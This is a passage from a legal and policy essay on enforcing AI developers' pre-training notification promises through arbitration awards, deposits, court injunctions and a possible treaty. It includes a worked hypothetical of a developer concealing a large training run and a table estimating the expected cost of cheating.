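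The **deposit** would be expensive. If a developer could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere and the bank paid 4 percent, setting aside $5 billion would cost the developer $300 million a year. A bank guarantee would cost less, but Russia's pressure on UniCredit showed that a guarantee is reliable only if the bank is free to pay. The bank should therefore have little business in the developer's home country.

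Software might be able to release the money automatically. Lehmann's *The New York Convention's Borderline* notes that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement's terms, offer the possibility of "self-enforcement" without a court. A bank that reads the award before paying would be slower, but it could notice a forgery or obey a judge's order to wait.

### Why not fine the developer instead?

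A regulator can fine a company without its consent, but courts usually refuse to collect another state's fines and taxes. In 1825 John Marshall, the American chief justice, wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In 1955 Britain's highest court refused to help India collect tax from a British company. Courts reason that punishing and taxing are acts of government, which a state may perform only on its own territory. Judges also do not want to decide which foreign governments' policies deserve their help. Many American states' laws on foreign money judgments exclude fines and taxes.

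If the European Commission fined a developer $5 billion, it could not expect a California court to collect the money. But if a tribunal in Geneva ordered the developer to pay that amount for breaking a contract, the court would by default have to enforce the order.

The difference is whose right the court enforces. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a New York law had made a director personally liable for his company's debts because he had signed a false statement. A creditor won in New York and then tried to collect elsewhere. The US Supreme Court and the Privy Council in London, which was hearing a Canadian appeal, both held that the law was not penal in the international sense because it gave a private person a remedy, even though the liability was harsh. An award for breach of contract is even less like a fine, because the developer agreed to the obligation.

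A foreign court may refuse to enforce a government's claim even when the claim is based on a contract. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer. The British government relied on Wright's duty of confidence as an employee, but the court held that it was really trying to protect its interests as a government. A contract between a developer and the EU's AI Office could face the same objection, which is another reason to make a private institute the claimant.

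### A concealed training run

Suppose that one signatory owns, in its own name, a headquarters, a data centre and $4 billion in the United States, $1 billion in an Irish bank and a second data centre in Japan.

1. In March the developer starts a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in its American data centre and does not tell the institute.
2. Six weeks later, the auditor notices that the data centre used far more electricity than the training logs would explain. An employee confirms that a large run is under way.
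3. The institute applies to the emergency arbitrator, who hears both sides by video. Three days later, the arbitrator orders the developer to suspend the run and preserve its records and every saved copy of the model.
4. The developer carries on. The institute asks a federal court in California to back the order.
5. Three arbitrators take over the case. The developer says it ran four separate experiments of 10^25 FLOP each, so none was above the threshold. The arbitrators reject this because each experiment continued training the same model.
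6. In September they find that the developer concealed the run deliberately. One award orders it to pay $5 billion, and another forbids it to use the model until the institute has tested it.
7. The bank pays from the deposit. If there were no deposit, the institute would have to seek the money in all three countries.

The example is deliberately easy, in that the developer owns its assets directly and an employee is willing to talk. A real developer might rent computers through a foreign affiliate and delete the logs. The contract would let the arbitrators assume that missing logs would have damaged the developer's case.

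### Could a court refuse to enforce the awards?

The developer would probably invoke the two refusal grounds that protect the enforcing country's own interests. One applies when that country's law does not allow arbitrators to decide the subject of the dispute, which lawyers call a lack of **arbitrability**. This objection would probably fail. In *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court sent a dispute over American competition law to arbitrators in Japan, although that law protects the public as well as the parties. Japan generally allows arbitration of civil disputes that the parties could settle themselves, and Switzerland, the seat, allows it for any claim involving an economic interest. Arbitrators could not convict the developer of a crime or decide whether it deserved a licence, but under the contract they would decide only whether it gave notice and what it owes if it did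 not.

**Public policy** is more difficult. The developer's first objection would be that $5 billion is a penalty for failing to send a letter, and the institute has lost far less than that. Swiss law helps because an agreed penalty is payable even if the creditor has suffered no loss, although a court may reduce an excessive one. English law has moved in a similar direction. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces, even though it had lost no money. The contract should explain why early warning of a dangerous model is worth so much and reserve the much smaller daily sum for honest mistakes. A court might still refuse to enforce the larger figure.

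The developer might also argue that **national security** required the run. The American military already uses advanced models, and in May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The developer could say that the Pentagon needed the new model urgently and that notifying a foreign institute would have helped China.

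American courts have been sceptical of broad arguments like this. In 1974 a federal appeals court in New York enforced an award against Parsons & Whittemore, an American company that had stopped building a paper mill in Egypt around the time of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Egypt had broken off relations with the United States, and the company said loyalty to American policy had required it to leave. The judges replied that the public policy exception did not protect every national political interest. In 2011 another appeals court confirmed an award for Iran's defence ministry against an American military contractor, despite US sanctions on Iran.

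Both of those awards were for money. An order about the model itself would be easier to resist on security grounds, so the tribunal in the example makes separate awards. A judge can then refuse to enforce the ban on using the model and still order payment. The security argument would also be weaker in Ireland and Japan, because the public policy exception protects the policy of the country whose court is asked to enforce the award. Irish and Japanese judges would have no legal duty to protect American military plans, though their governments might want to avoid a dispute with the United States.

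Secrecy could also let the developer object that it had no fair chance to present its case. The US government reviews some advanced models under a voluntary framework that it has not published, and a coalition letter from ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. A developer might tell the tribunal that officials approved the run but forbade it to produce the documents. If the tribunal ignored this, a court might find the procedure unfair. The contract should state that government approval does not excuse a failure to give notice, which would make the secret documents irrelevant to whether the developer broke its promise.

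### Would a court stop the run?

No court appears to have enforced an arbitral order to stop training an AI model, but American judges have enforced comparable orders. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a London tribunal's order that the advertising company Publicis hand over tax records, even though the rest of the arbitration was unfinished. The court treated the order as an award because the order finally settled that one issue. A judge could also issue an injunction without an order from the tribunal. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California held, in *Toyo Tire v. Continental Tire*, that a court may preserve the parties' positions until arbitrators can decide.

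The institute's chances would depend heavily on how precisely it described the order it wanted. American injunctions must set out in reasonable detail what a party may not do. An order to "train safely" would be too vague, but a judge could forbid the developer to continue a named run at a named data centre. If the managers disobeyed, the judge could jail them for contempt until they complied. In Japan, a court can order a party to pay for each day it keeps doing something forbidden, so the institute would have some protection if the developer moved the run there.

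The government's position might decide the case. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, which lower courts had imposed to protect whales. It found that the public interest in a prepared Navy clearly outweighed the possible harm to the animals. A developer with a defence contract would rely on that decision, and a letter of support from the Pentagon would greatly strengthen its argument.

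But the government does not always side with developers. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. If officials shared the institute's concern, a judge would have little reason to refuse, though the government could then probably stop the model without the institute's help.

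An American court would therefore probably suspend a private, commercial training run if the tribunal had already ordered the suspension and the government did not object. It would probably refuse if the government credibly said the run served national defence. Even a willing court might need several weeks, by which time the run could be finished. The second award in the example, which forbids using the finished model, may be more useful than an order to stop training it.

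### What cheating would cost

The table uses assumed numbers to estimate what a developer should expect to lose by concealing a run. The chance of detection is 50 percent, and the chance that the tribunal then rules against the developer is 80 percent. An institute that had to search for assets would collect 90 percent of the $5 billion.

| How the institute gets paid | Calculation | Expected cost to the developer |
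|---|---|---|
| Through the courts, without delay | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Through the courts, after four years | $1.8 billion ÷ 1.1^4 | $1.23 billion |
| From the deposit, at once | 0.5 × 0.8 × $5 billion | $2 billion |
| From the deposit, with a 90 percent chance of detection | 0.9 × 0.8 × $5 billion | $3.6 billion |

The second row discounts the payment by 10 percent a year, because a company can use the money profitably until it has to pay. Interest on the award would reduce that advantage, but the roughly 2.5 percent a year that Russia owes in the Yukos case would raise the expected cost only to about $1.36 billion. The contract should therefore set a much higher rate.

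Two billion dollars is small compared with the companies' value. OpenAI was seeking funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's draft prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. If a secret run raised OpenAI's value by more than about 0.14 percent, or Anthropic's by more than 0.1 percent, cheating would be profitable even with the deposit.

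But that comparison exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because the contract does not prohibit large runs. An honest developer could train the same model after waiting 30 days, so a cheater gains only a month's head start and some secrecy. That month would be worth $2 billion only if the model earned profits at a rate of $24 billion a year. A very successful model might earn that much, but many would not.

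A contract that banned large runs altogether would be much harder to enforce with money. If the forbidden model were worth $100 billion to its developer, the award would have to be $250 billion to make cheating unprofitable at the same odds. Few companies could deposit that, and a court would be much more likely to call it an unlawful penalty.

Better detection would add more to the expected cost of deception than faster payment would. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 90 percent adds $1.6 billion, while replacing a four-year wait with immediate payment adds about $770 million. The money needed for a very large deposit might therefore be better spent on inspectors and whistleblower rewards. These figures exclude the customers and investors a developer could lose once its deception became public, which might cost it more than the award.

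### Competition law

If leading developers agree among themselves to slow down training, a customer or rival could accuse them of restricting competition. Both American and EU law can punish such agreements, even when the companies have good motives. The illustrative contract reduces this risk because each developer makes its promise to the institute separately and remains free to train any model after giving notice. The institute must not pass one developer's plans to another, because competitors could then use the notices to coordinate.

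The 30-day wait would still apply to all of them, so a careful lawyer would want official approval. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) that American states can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaching federal competition law. Since *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court has exempted some restrictions on competition that a state itself adopts. Private companies generally qualify only if the state has a clear policy of allowing their cooperation and actively supervises it. California could therefore protect the agreement in American courts, but its decision would not bind the European Commission.

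### Companies that never sign

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined recent calls for regulation by five developers, including Microsoft, and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". We therefore cannot tell from a company's public support for regulation whether it would accept this contract.

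Large customers such as defence ministries, banks and insurers could give developers a reason to sign by buying only from those that had. The Pentagon could add this condition to its existing agreements with eight AI companies. A smaller developer would reasonably object to a $5 billion deposit, which could keep it out of the market. The contract should set deposits and damages in proportion to a developer's revenue or spending on computing power, though this would weaken the deterrent for a small company that builds something very dangerous.

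A developer that sells mainly to domestic customers, or has a government willing to fund it, could ignore this pressure. Signatories might then fear losing their lead and demand the right to leave the contract. If leaving required long notice, the institute would at least know early that the arrangement was breaking down.

### Open-weight models

Meta and Nvidia have both released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If one turns out to be dangerous, an award against the developer cannot retrieve the copies, and the people who hold them have never agreed to arbitrate. Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model is often cheap, so the institute would also have to test what the model could do without them.

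The contract would therefore need a second duty for these models, such as giving 60 days' notice before publishing the weights and letting the institute test the model during that time. The emergency arbitrator could postpone publication if the tests revealed a serious danger.

Theft of a model's weights could have the same result as publishing them. The developer could promise to keep its weights on a system that meets a specified security standard, and to pay if it broke that promise and somebody stole them. The $5 billion deposit would then help compensate victims, but it might cover very little of the harm from a major attack.

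### What a treaty would add

Much of this contract could work under the present New York Convention, but a treaty could close the gaps the Convention leaves to national courts. It could require every member to treat disputes over AI testing as commercial and suitable for arbitration, whatever reservations the member had made. It could also oblige courts to enforce an emergency arbitrator's order within, say, 72 hours, and let judges compel evidence from cloud providers and electricity companies that had not signed the contract.

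The national security clause would be the hardest to negotiate, because no major power would let arbitrators decide what its defence required. The treaty could instead allow a government to block an order about a model by publishing a certificate signed by a minister. The developer would still have to pay the damages, and the other members would learn that the government had taken responsibility for the run. Governments would probably use this power less often than companies would use a general exception they could invoke themselves.

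Members could also promise to collect each other's regulatory fines. EU countries already do this for some penalties under a 2005 framework decision, but they share a court and much of their law. The United States is unlikely to let the European Commission collect fines from American developers through American courts. A treaty could more plausibly protect the institute, its arbitrators and its bank from retaliatory lawsuits like those Russian courts have allowed.

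*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) contends that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But at a summit in India in February 2026, the American government's delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance" in favour of national control over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

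A treaty limited to enforcing private contracts might be easier for the US government to accept than an international regulator. The United States has enforced foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention since 1970, and American companies would choose whether to sign the contracts. But an administration that opposes global governance would probably object to the clauses on emergency orders and national security, because they would give foreign arbitrators some influence over American technology.
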